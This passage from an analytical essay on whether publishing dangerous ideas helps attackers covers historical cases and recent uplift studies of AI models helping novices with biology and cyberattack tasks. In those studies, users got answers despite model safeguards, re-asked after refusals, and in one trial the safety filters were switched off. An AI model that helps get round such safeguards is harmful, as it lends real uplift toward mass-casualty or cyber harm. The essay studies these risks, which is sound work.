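However, the copycats had a successful example to follow as well as an idea. Shops had sold unsealed medicines for generations, and poisoning was a well-known way to kill. The Chicago killer showed that the method worked, that a person could get away with it, and that the whole country would pay attention. A 1981 article speculating about unsealed bottles would have shown none of this. The copycats are good evidence that a publicised success spreads a method, but they are weak evidence about whether discussion alone would do so.

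### Vehicle attacks

Vehicle attacks are a better test, because people discussed the method for years before it became common in Europe and North America. A woman drove a lorry into a crowd in Prague in 1973, killing eight people. Palestinian attackers used vehicles against Israelis long before the method spread in Western countries. One reader of Kingsley's argument recalled commentators asking between 2001 and 2005 why terrorists did not simply run people over. In 2006 the security expert Bruce Schneier held a contest for readers to invent terrorist plots and received hundreds of entries. No visible wave of attacks followed any of this.

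Security commentary may not reach many terrorists. But in 2010 the English-language magazine of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen recommended vehicle attacks directly to sympathisers in the West, and even then very few acted on it for several years. Vehicle attacks began to increase after September 2014, when an Islamic State spokesman told followers to use whatever means they had, including cars. In July 2016 an attacker killed 86 people with a lorry in Nice, and attacks in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York followed within sixteen months.

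If ignorance had been the main obstacle, the 2010 article should have removed it for many potential attackers. One alternative explanation for the rise in vehicle attacks is Islamic State's ideology. The group welcomed almost any killing, whereas al-Qaeda's leaders had preferred spectacular attacks on symbolic targets and might not have thought killing a few pedestrians was worth a follower's life. Islamic State also attracted far more supporters in the West. If one attacker in twenty uses a vehicle, an increase from 100 attackers to 1,000 raises the number of vehicle attacks from 5 to 50, even if nobody has learned anything. Better surveillance may also have pushed attackers towards simpler methods by making bombings harder to organise.

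Vehicle attacks spread to people who hated Islamic State, so ideology can't be the whole explanation. In 2017 a man drove a van into Muslims near a London mosque, and a white supremacist drove a car into protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia. In 2018 a man angry at women ran over and killed pedestrians in Toronto. *'I Did My Bit'* (Miller and Hayward, 2019) treats vehicle attacks as imitation, in which attackers with quite different causes copy one another.

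| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion supplies the idea | Attacks rise soon after people describe the method in public. | They did not rise noticeably after 2001–2005, 2006 or 2010. |
| A group calls for attacks | Attacks rise after the call, among the group's followers. | They rose after 2014, but people with other causes joined in. |
| A successful attack inspires others | Attacks rise after a deadly, widely reported case, whatever the attacker's cause. | Several followed Nice, including some by the group's enemies. |

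The second and third explanations fit the record better than the first, and both probably contain some truth. The record doesn't rule out some effect from discussion. An attacker in 2016 may have remembered something he read in 2010, and a method people already know may spread faster once somebody succeeds with it. But a large effect from discussion alone should have been visible by 2014.

### Does success spread a method?

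Holden (1986), in *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking*, analysed the timing of hijackings in the United States between 1968 and 1972. Successful hijackings led to further attempts of the same type, but failed ones had no detectable effect. Newspapers reported the failures too, so if hearing about the method had been enough to prompt imitation, the failures should also have produced imitators. However, successful hijackings may have received more coverage, which could partly explain the difference.

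Studies of shootings find some contagion but can't separate its causes well. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers and colleagues (2015) estimated that each mass killing with firearms in the United States prompted an average of at least 0.3 more, during about 13 days of heightened risk. If each of those prompts 0.3 more in turn, the total is 0.3 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.43 further mass killings for each original one. They inferred this from timing alone, without evidence about what any killer had read. People already know that guns can kill, so the effect presumably works through motive and attention more than through new knowledge.

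This somewhat weakens Kingsley's argument about simple methods. Coverage of successful attacks seems to be the most dangerous publicity, and a defender who describes an untried weakness encourages attackers much less. But these studies can detect only attacks that follow quickly and in some number. They would probably miss a single capable person who reads about an idea, thinks it over for years and acts once, and that person matters most for a weapon that could cause a pandemic.

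### A bomb design from public sources

An attacker who has the idea still has to carry it out. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how hard the design step would be. It asked young physicists, three in all, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. They had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons design beyond what anyone could read.

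They couldn't carry out dangerous experiments, so they described each one in detail, and the laboratory's specialists told them what the result would have been. They chose the harder of two known approaches because the easier one seemed too simple to prove much. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had produced a design that the laboratory judged credible.

The result is strong evidence that secrecy about design was already a weak barrier for a state with a few good physicists. Another public article in 1967 would have helped such a state very little. But the physicists never had to obtain the nuclear material, which is usually considered the hardest part, or build and test a device. Some of the world's best weapons designers also gave them answers that a real programme would have needed experiments to get. Those experiments would have taken time and money, and some would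 have gone wrong.

The laboratory had also told them what to look for. Their success shows that capable people can find a design once somebody gives them the goal and pays them to pursue it. It does not show that such people would take up the goal unprompted, or what a small group without trained physicists could do with the same library.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet Union

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had the money and motivation that most terrorist groups lack. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). They found that the biological programme failed. The group released material several times, but nobody is known to have died from it. The chemical programme was much more capable. Its attacks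 on the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about twenty people and injured thousands.

Aum had university graduates who could read the scientific literature, so a shortage of published information does not explain why its biological programme failed and its chemical programme succeeded. Danzig and colleagues point to practical skill, which mattered more in biology because living organisms behave less predictably than chemicals. The group had a capable chemist, but the leaders of the biological work lacked important experience. Even the chemists found it hard to spread what they had made. Both programmes had repeated accidents, but the group's leaders did not stop them.

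Danzig and colleagues did not find this very reassuring. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. Aum's failure depended partly on who happened to join, and a group with a more skilled biologist might have done better with the same books. A paper that solved such a group's hardest problem could have helped it a great deal.

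In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological weapons programmes have rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they invested. She considers the lack of specialised knowledge the greatest barrier, and thinks a programme's management determines whether people can use and share what they know. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but secrecy kept scientists at different sites from learning from one another. When officials moved production of one weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff needed several years to make the process work, even with detailed instructions and help from experienced people.

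The Soviet Union eventually built its weapons, which fits Dennis's view that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it. A state can withstand several years of delay, but a terrorist group that needs secrecy may not survive that long, so this barrier protects people from small groups far better than from governments.

These programmes are also more than thirty years old. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded the barrier. A beginner can now watch a skilled person at work on video, and an AI model will answer questions that once required an experienced colleague.

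### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether such help is enough. In their trial, AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed a sequence of laboratory tasks. The participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had no instructions and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The AI companies had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so they can't explain the result.

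Fewer than 7% of either group completed the core sequence. Almost everyone had expected a larger effect. Before the results came in, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did better, however, on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI users who succeeded at this task did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In a model that combined all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical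 task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

Both the AI users and the internet users rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like or how to handle equipment. During the trial, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

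The internet group may be more informative for disputes about publication. Its members had access to the open scientific literature, a working laboratory and all the materials, but 71 of the 76 failed to complete the sequence, which suggests that most beginners can do only part of the work with public information alone. A real novice attacker would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials without attracting notice, although he might work for longer than eight weeks.

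### On a computer and at the bench

AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no biology experience difficult questions and design problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also scored higher than experts without it on three of the four question sets that both groups answered.

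The comparison with experts makes the novices look better than it should, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study also had only 57 participants, who knew which group they were in. But a fourfold difference is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so people who learn to use them well may gain more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

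The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a similar result for planning. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet. The difference in their chance of success is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. UK AISI also found in internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. The link UK AISI found is weak evidence that AI caused the success, since heavier users may simply have been more diligent.

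*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with inexperienced employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. The records of Hong's trial suggest that bad advice also held participants back, so AI may not have supplied all the knowledge they needed.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for a task that began with choices a person could make entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had requested several options and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of those succeeded. That is a success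 rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted as ready.

So more than half of these people were attempting something that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Mid-2025 models had often given them wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. If all 60 had started with a sound plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work, and it covers only one of the several tasks in the full sequence. Still, the trial now looks like weaker evidence that lack of skill is a permanent barrier, and more like a measurement of what models could do in the summer of 2025.

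### Computer attacks by novices

If a lack of tacit laboratory knowledge were the only thing holding novices back, AI should help them far more with cyberattacks than with laboratory work, because most cyberattacks need no manual skill. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* with 157 people, half of whom had AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models from 2025. Nearly everyone failed the harder simulated attacks with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

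On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. It helped novices most with the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this an "onboarding" effect, in which AI gives people enough basic skill and motivation to keep going. Hong's AI users also started more tasks and got further before failing. In both trials, AI from 2025 seems to have been better at helping beginners start than at helping them finish.

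Half of the AI users in the computer trial were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times, so a model without safeguards might have helped them more. Participants in both trials also worked for a limited time as part of an experiment, and a determined attacker who keeps going for months may benefit more from help with getting started than they did.

### What newer models change

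A laboratory trial takes months to plan and run, and by the time researchers publish it, companies have usually released better models. Most of the evidence on models from late 2026 therefore comes from tests on computers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest model remained highly capable in biology, but that its changes from earlier models were mixed and did not amount to a distinct step up. Hong's trial suggests that such scores are a poor measure of what a novice can do in a laboratory, though Rodriguez's analysis gives reason to expect the gap between test scores and laboratory performance to shrink.

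How far the tacit knowledge barrier can shrink depends on which skills are missing. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use the term for skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, so a beginner's lack of experience offers less protection than many experts assume.

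Hong's data partly support Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be hard for untrained people. But very few completed the whole sequence, so basic skills that are easy to learn separately may still be hard to combine. Jia and colleagues also point to the 131,500 biology degrees that American students earned in a single year. Most of those students had teachers and years of practice, whereas an attacker working in secret may have neither. The degrees are better evidence that many people already have the skills than that a novice could learn them alone.

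Expert judgement remains difficult for AI as well. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them what to do next. The grading criteria came from what the laboratories had actually decided, and the two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of them. Two good scientists might disagree about such a decision, so a low score does not always mean a bad choice. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely picked the right next experiment.

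A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to see which part of it mattered. If the same is true of dangerous work, a short public remark about which approach looks promising could help a novice with an AI model considerably more than a novice without one, because the model could supply much of the missing detail.

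## Does a withheld idea stay withheld?

Keeping a dangerous idea quiet protects people only until somebody else finds it. Silence can give defenders time to prepare if rediscovery takes twenty years, but it may do more harm than good if rediscovery takes two months. The discoverer usually has to guess how long it will take, as the physicists who first understood nuclear fission did in 1939.

### Nuclear fission

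In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found signs that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch published the explanation two months later. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction, perhaps making a bomb possible. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who was likely to look for the same neutrons, and suggested they keep such results out of the journals.

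Joliot-Curie's team found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia found them at almost the same time, and asked an American journal to hold their papers while they tried to persuade the French to withhold further results. Joliot-Curie refused in early April. The news was already reaching the press, and he had little reason to believe every laboratory would keep to an agreement. The Americans then published too, and the French followed with an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. That same month, physicists in two German cities alerted their government to the possible uses of uranium. Historians often link these approaches to the French results.

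Secrecy became easier once the war had started. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both in Britain, estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that they sent the result only through military channels, although Frisch had published openly on fission about a year earlier. In the United States, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that reviewed papers on fission before journals printed them. The system was voluntary, and in June 1940 an American journal still published the discovery of a new element made from uranium. British scientists protested.

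Keeping the general ideas secret gained little time. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor might turn ordinary uranium into a new bomb material, and he agreed to withhold his paper. By July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had proposed much the same idea in a report to the German army, and physicists in Cambridge had reached it too. All of them had read the same open literature up to 1939 and were asking the same question.

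Withholding a measurement may have achieved more. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish their finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Germany and overestimated its absorption, probably because of impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies later attacked. If Fermi had published his figure, Bothe's colleagues might have noticed the error. Some historians doubt that the secrecy mattered so much, because German officials knew that purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much. Still, it makes sense that withholding the measurement would achieve more than withholding Turner's paper, since anyone who thinks about the problem can rediscover an idea, while repeating a measurement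 takes equipment, pure materials and some luck.

Outsiders could also notice the silence. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and was disappointed that nobody abroad responded. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library and found that the leading Western nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet project.

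Flerov's inference was correct, but it may not have changed much. Soviet spies had obtained a British report on the bomb in autumn 1941, and the government did not order work to resume until September 1942. His letter probably strengthened the case for a project officials already had other reasons to consider. The gap in publication also revealed very little physics, since a missing paper can show that a subject is important but not what its author found. Hiding the subject's importance as well would require continuing to publish harmless papers on it.

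### The *Progressive* case

The American government drew attention to a secret much more directly in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, wrote an article for a small magazine, *The Progressive*, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He pieced it together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy excluded citizens from the debate about nuclear weapons and did not stop anyone else from getting the weapons.

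The government went to court, and in March a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* from publishing the article. He accepted that wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe the constitutional right to free speech, but he gave more weight to his fear that wrongly allowing it could open the way to nuclear war. The case gave other people a reason to look for the secret. A researcher working with the magazine's lawyers found sensitive reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had placed them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in weapons, ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb and set out what he had learned in a long letter to a senator. When a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in September, the government dropped its case. The magazine published the article that November.

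The injunction delayed the article by about six months and turned it into national news. Readers also learned from the lawsuit that Morland had got something important right, which they could not have known from the article alone because he was a journalist with no training in weapons design. Bostrom's similar example is the ban on *Spycatcher*, which made people want to read a dull book but didn't help them judge whether a technical claim was true.

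It is less clear that the article made anyone more dangerous. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with its help, and a country would need a working fission bomb and a large industry before it could make much use of the general principle. The case shows how a public fight can spread a secret, but it is little evidence of how often such secrets reach someone who can use them.

### How often people find the same software flaw

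There are only a few historical cases, and people remember the dramatic ones. But there are thousands of software flaws, so researchers can count how often two people find the same one. Two 2017 studies found very different rates.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND used data on about 200 exploits, or working methods of attack, that a private group had kept secret. The exploits targeted flaws unknown to the software makers. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Android and the Chrome and Firefox browsers. They estimated that at least two people independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year.

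Part of the difference comes from the data each team used. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to companies that invite the public to look for flaws and often pay for them, so many people were searching the same code with similar tools. The exploits in the RAND data came from specialists who wanted flaws that would last, and who presumably avoided ones that anyone could find. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so its data would not include a flaw that a foreign intelligence agency had also found and kept quiet about. Both figures could be right for their own kind of flaw, though both probably miss some rediscoveries.

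Both also date from before AI models could search large programs for flaws, so they are best read as a record of how fast people working mostly by hand found the same flaws. That rate has probably risen since, at least for flaws that an AI model finds easily.

### How long a secret lasts

Small yearly rates add up. If somebody else finds a secret with probability *q* in any one year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it survives for *t* years is

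(1 − *q*)ᵗ.

| Yearly rate of rediscovery | Survives 90 days | Survives 1 year | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 99% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 20% (the top of Herr and colleagues' range) | 95% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% (invented) | 84% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

A secret has an even chance of lasting nearly twelve years at RAND's rate, and about three years at 20%. Someone who needs a secret to last ninety days can therefore reasonably rely on it even when someone who needs ten years can't, which is one reason short embargoes are much easier to defend than permanent silence.

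Real rates are not constant, however. For Android, Herr and colleagues found that the share of flaws with a second discoverer reached 20% within 90 days but only a little over 21% within 120. With a constant yearly rate of 21%, the formula would predict just under 6% in the first 90 days. People seem to find the same flaw at about the same time, perhaps because a new tool or a new version of the program has led them to examine the same code. The count also misses later rediscoveries, since nobody reports a flaw again after the company has fixed it. Either way, the first weeks of an embargo may be riskier than the table suggests.

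It also matters who rediscovers a flaw. Most of the second discoverers in the Android data were reporting the flaw so that the company would fix it. When a secret ends this way, keeping it has served its purpose. Attackers must rediscover flaws at a lower rate than all finders combined, but nobody can measure their rate well because they don't report what they find.

### Google's hidden circuits

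In 2026 a team at Google tried to publish the conclusion of some dangerous research while withholding the method. The research concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. A large enough quantum computer could break this encryption, but nobody has built one. Defenders need to know how large the computer would have to be, because that affects how quickly they must replace the encryption.

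Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher on the team, had found a way to carry out such an attack with about a tenth of the resources. He explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that he had published similar improvements before, but that this time people questioned whether he should. He doesn't think powerful quantum computers are likely within a few years, but puts the chance above 10%. If they came that soon, some companies would not have replaced their encryption in time, and a better attack might help attackers more than defenders.

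As a compromise, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced in March 2026 what a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptocurrencies would require, but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the machine. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports two designs. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer, and 90 million of the most demanding basic operations. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million of those operations. Babbush and Neven estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could run either design in a few minutes.

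Readers would normally have had to trust such numbers, and a false alarm can itself damage a cryptocurrency. The team therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by a security company, gives a simple example of such a proof. Somebody runs a program that adds two secret numbers, 2 and 3, and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's version, the secret input was the circuit. The program ran it on 9,024 random test cases, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and operations. An ordinary computer could do this because each circuit performs only one step of the attack and uses operations that are easy to simulate.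 The proof showed that Google had a circuit that passed the tests and stayed within the stated limits.

### Two months

About two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits exposed a weakness in the proof by publishing a forged one that Google's checking software accepted. The forgery appeared to show that Trail of Bits had a circuit with 1,164 qubits and none of the resource-intensive operations. The real circuit used almost six million of them and relied on steps that no quantum computer could perform. Two mistakes in Google's program had let Trail of Bits hide both facts. Google corrected the program, and its scientific results were unaffected. But until then, anyone who relied on the proof was also relying on software that outsiders had barely examined. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the program and explained how to use it.

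The secret lasted about two months. On June 1, Schrottenloher (2026) published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which described circuits almost as small as Google's, and released the code. His smallest used 1,192 qubits for the central step, compared with Google's 1,175, and his circuits needed between 6.5% and 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. He wrote that he was following earlier researchers, who had made their results fully reproducible, and left it to others to discuss Google's arguments for secrecy.

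Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, because the team had already published the most important part, a more efficient way to multiply. Multiplication uses more resources than any other step in the attack, and the method had appeared a few months before the announcement in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who wanted the hidden circuits had only to "read over our prior papers and put two and two together". Schrottenloher credits the main idea of his circuits to an earlier paper that had used it for another purpose.

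Different scientific results often rely on the same ideas and techniques, so hiding one result may mean hiding several harmless ones. Gidney calls secrets "contagious" for this reason. A biologist faces the same problem when withholding a dangerous experiment but publishing the technique that made it possible.

### Telling people that there is a secret

Gidney now thinks that the team should simply have published. He gives three reasons why announcing a secret with a zero-knowledge proof is likely to fail:

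- It attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks that wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. The announcement led directly to a public challenge to find better circuits.
- It tells people that a solution exists, so they no longer have to worry that they are wasting their time.
- It identifies who knows the secret, and therefore whom to threaten.

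The earlier formula also applies to the first reason. Suppose that ten specialists work on a problem and each has a 1% chance of solving it in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If publicity raises their number to 1,000 and the newcomers are equally good, the chance is more than 99.9%. If each newcomer has only a hundredth of a specialist's chance, the overall chance is about 18%. The harm from publicity therefore depends mainly on whether it attracts capable people. Schrottenloher was already an expert who had worked on the same problem.

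Because he was an expert, it is also hard to know how much the announcement sped him up. Trail of Bits used another paper on the same computationally demanding step, which Han Luo and colleagues released only days after Google's. Luo's group must have done most of that work before they could have heard of the secret. Several groups were improving these attacks in 2026, and one of them has since published a design that needs only 835 logical qubits. Somebody would probably have caught up with Google before long even if it had said nothing.

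The dates fit Gidney's explanation. His improvement stayed private for about nine months before the team announced that it existed, and for two months afterward. But the paper that revealed the key technique came out during those nine months, so outsiders had access to it for only part of that time. A single case can't separate the effect of the paper from that of the announcement. A reader of Aaronson's blog mentioned a similar case from 2017, in which researchers announced an attack on a widely used encryption product but withheld the details, and someone else reconstructed the attack within a week.

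Neither case is good evidence about secrets that outsiders don't know exist. Turner's idea about bomb material is a better test, because only a small circle knew he had it, and it also stayed secret for about two months. Fermi's graphite figure seems to have stayed secret much longer. Nobody can count the secrets that are still intact, so the known cases make secrecy look less durable than it is.

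### Is it like fission?

Google's announcement reminded Aaronson of Frisch and Peierls, and he wondered in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (Aaronson) whether quantum computing would soon reach the point at which physicists stopped publishing in 1940. He had warned in his earlier post that researchers would eventually stop publishing estimates of what it takes to break real encryption, and might have stopped already. But he doubted that Google's secrecy would help much, because other groups would probably find a smaller circuit soon after learning that one existed.

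The cryptographers Aaronson most respected objected strongly to the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish, even if this frightened people who still used vulnerable encryption, since perhaps they needed to be frightened. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* (Aaronson), he describes a similar exchange with the cryptographer Nadia Heninger. She defended open publication after a waiting period, often 90 days, and thought the same principle applied even when the stakes were unusually high. She moved him towards thinking that researchers who find more efficient attacks should probably disclose them.

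The cryptographers have the stronger argument in the case of encryption, because people can replace a system once they know it is vulnerable. Reading about atomic bombs in 1940 would not have helped anyone make cities resistant to them. Frisch and Peierls also had an enemy who was looking for the same answer and might have acted on it within a few years. Nobody in the spring of 2026 had a machine that could run Google's circuits, so hiding them for two months protected nobody directly. To be useful, the secret would have had to last until such machines existed and then until the slowest companies had changed their encryption. Google aims to change its own by 2029. A secret with a 20% chance of being rediscovered each year has about a 50% chance of lasting three years, and this one was much more likely to be rediscovered.

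In a version of the already-known view, one of Aaronson's readers argued that any organisation able to build a large quantum computer could surely work out how to attack encryption with it. That may be true of a government. But companies are likely to rent out time on their quantum computers, and Aaronson points out that hackers could then submit somebody else's circuits even if they couldn't design their own.

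Trail of Bits makes a more practical complaint. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the public eventually gets the details, and defenders use them. A zero-knowledge proof can show that people urgently need to act, but it can't replace the details, and Google gave no date for releasing them. Schrottenloher in effect made them public.

Gidney's judgment that the benefits were "negligible" may still be too harsh. Unlike silence, the announcement gave companies a credible reason to hurry, and it gave people time to debate what to do. But open publication would have given companies the same reason without requiring them to trust the checking software.

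### When AI systems find the same thing

In all of these cases, whether the idea stayed withheld depended on how many capable people were looking for it. AI may add to the number searching, because a company can now set thousands of copies of a capable model to work on one problem, and other companies have similar models.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that two classes of mathematical problem, VP and VNP, are different. Leslie Valiant had posed the question, which concerns how many additions and multiplications a computer needs to evaluate certain formulas, in 1979. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called the proof the year's most important result in its field so far. Later the same day, OpenAI released its own proof, though Anthropic's result is somewhat stronger. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reported that the releases were about four hours apart and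 that the proofs share some ideas but differ in some key steps. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought after a first look that the techniques were similar.

The problem had resisted specialists for 47 years, so two solutions in one day can hardly be a coincidence. The announcements came four hours apart, but the discoveries may have been much further apart, and either could have come first. OpenAI could not have found, written up and formally checked a proof in an afternoon, so it must already have had most of one. It may have had it for weeks and released it when it saw that a rival had published.

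According to *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis the month before. The hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how slow any method for solving certain logic problems must be.

The process is easier to see in a smaller case, because the researchers explained how they came to the problem. In July 2026 Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and two professors in California submitted separate proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Ragavan and one of the professors had heard the same open question at a talk earlier that month. Both teams gave it to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and credited the model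 with the core ideas, though they used it in different ways. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years before.

This suggests that once a good enough model is on sale, anyone who thinks to ask certain questions can get the answers. Prabhanjan Ananth, one of the professors, said that people's first reaction to an open problem is now to see whether the model can solve it. Withholding the answer to such a question achieves little if the question is public. For a dangerous subject, the question may therefore be the most important part to withhold.

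But nearly simultaneous results are not always independent. In September 2026 rumours spread that Anthropic's models had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI then announced a full solution, found by a system that at one point ran 10,000 AI agents. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, working with a colleague from Anthropic, had an almost identical solution to one part of the problem. Buckmaster had spoken with OpenAI's researchers two days before the announcement, and he publicly questioned how OpenAI had arrived at its approach. Whoever is right, a rival that hears a rumour of success can set thousands of AI agents to work on the problem within hours, which is Gidney's second reason on a larger scale.

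These examples probably overstate how quickly AI will rediscover a typical secret. Both companies were competing to solve famous problems, and a computer can check a mathematical proof without any experiment. A worrying result in a virology laboratory may concern a question that nobody else has asked, and the answer may depend on an experiment that no model can run. Reproducing Fermi's graphite figure would still require a laboratory and pure graphite. AI should speed up rediscovery much more for secrets that somebody can deduce from published work, such as Google's circuits, than for secrets that depend on new physical data.

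Faster rediscovery also matters less if defenders work faster. Suppose that AI raises the yearly chance of rediscovery from 10% to 50%. A secret that must last three years then has a 12.5% chance of surviving, down from 73%. But if AI also helps defenders finish the repair in six months, the secret has a 71% chance of lasting long enough, almost the same as before. Programmers may be able to fix a flaw in a single program that quickly. Replacing the encryption in millions of devices or stockpiling a vaccine takes years, for reasons that have little to do with how fast anyone can think.

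Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding weaknesses they found in current encryption, but these may not stay secret. The two companies found them separately, so a third with a comparable model could find them too, and it can now learn from a public statement that they exist.

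## Do defenders or attackers gain more from disclosure?

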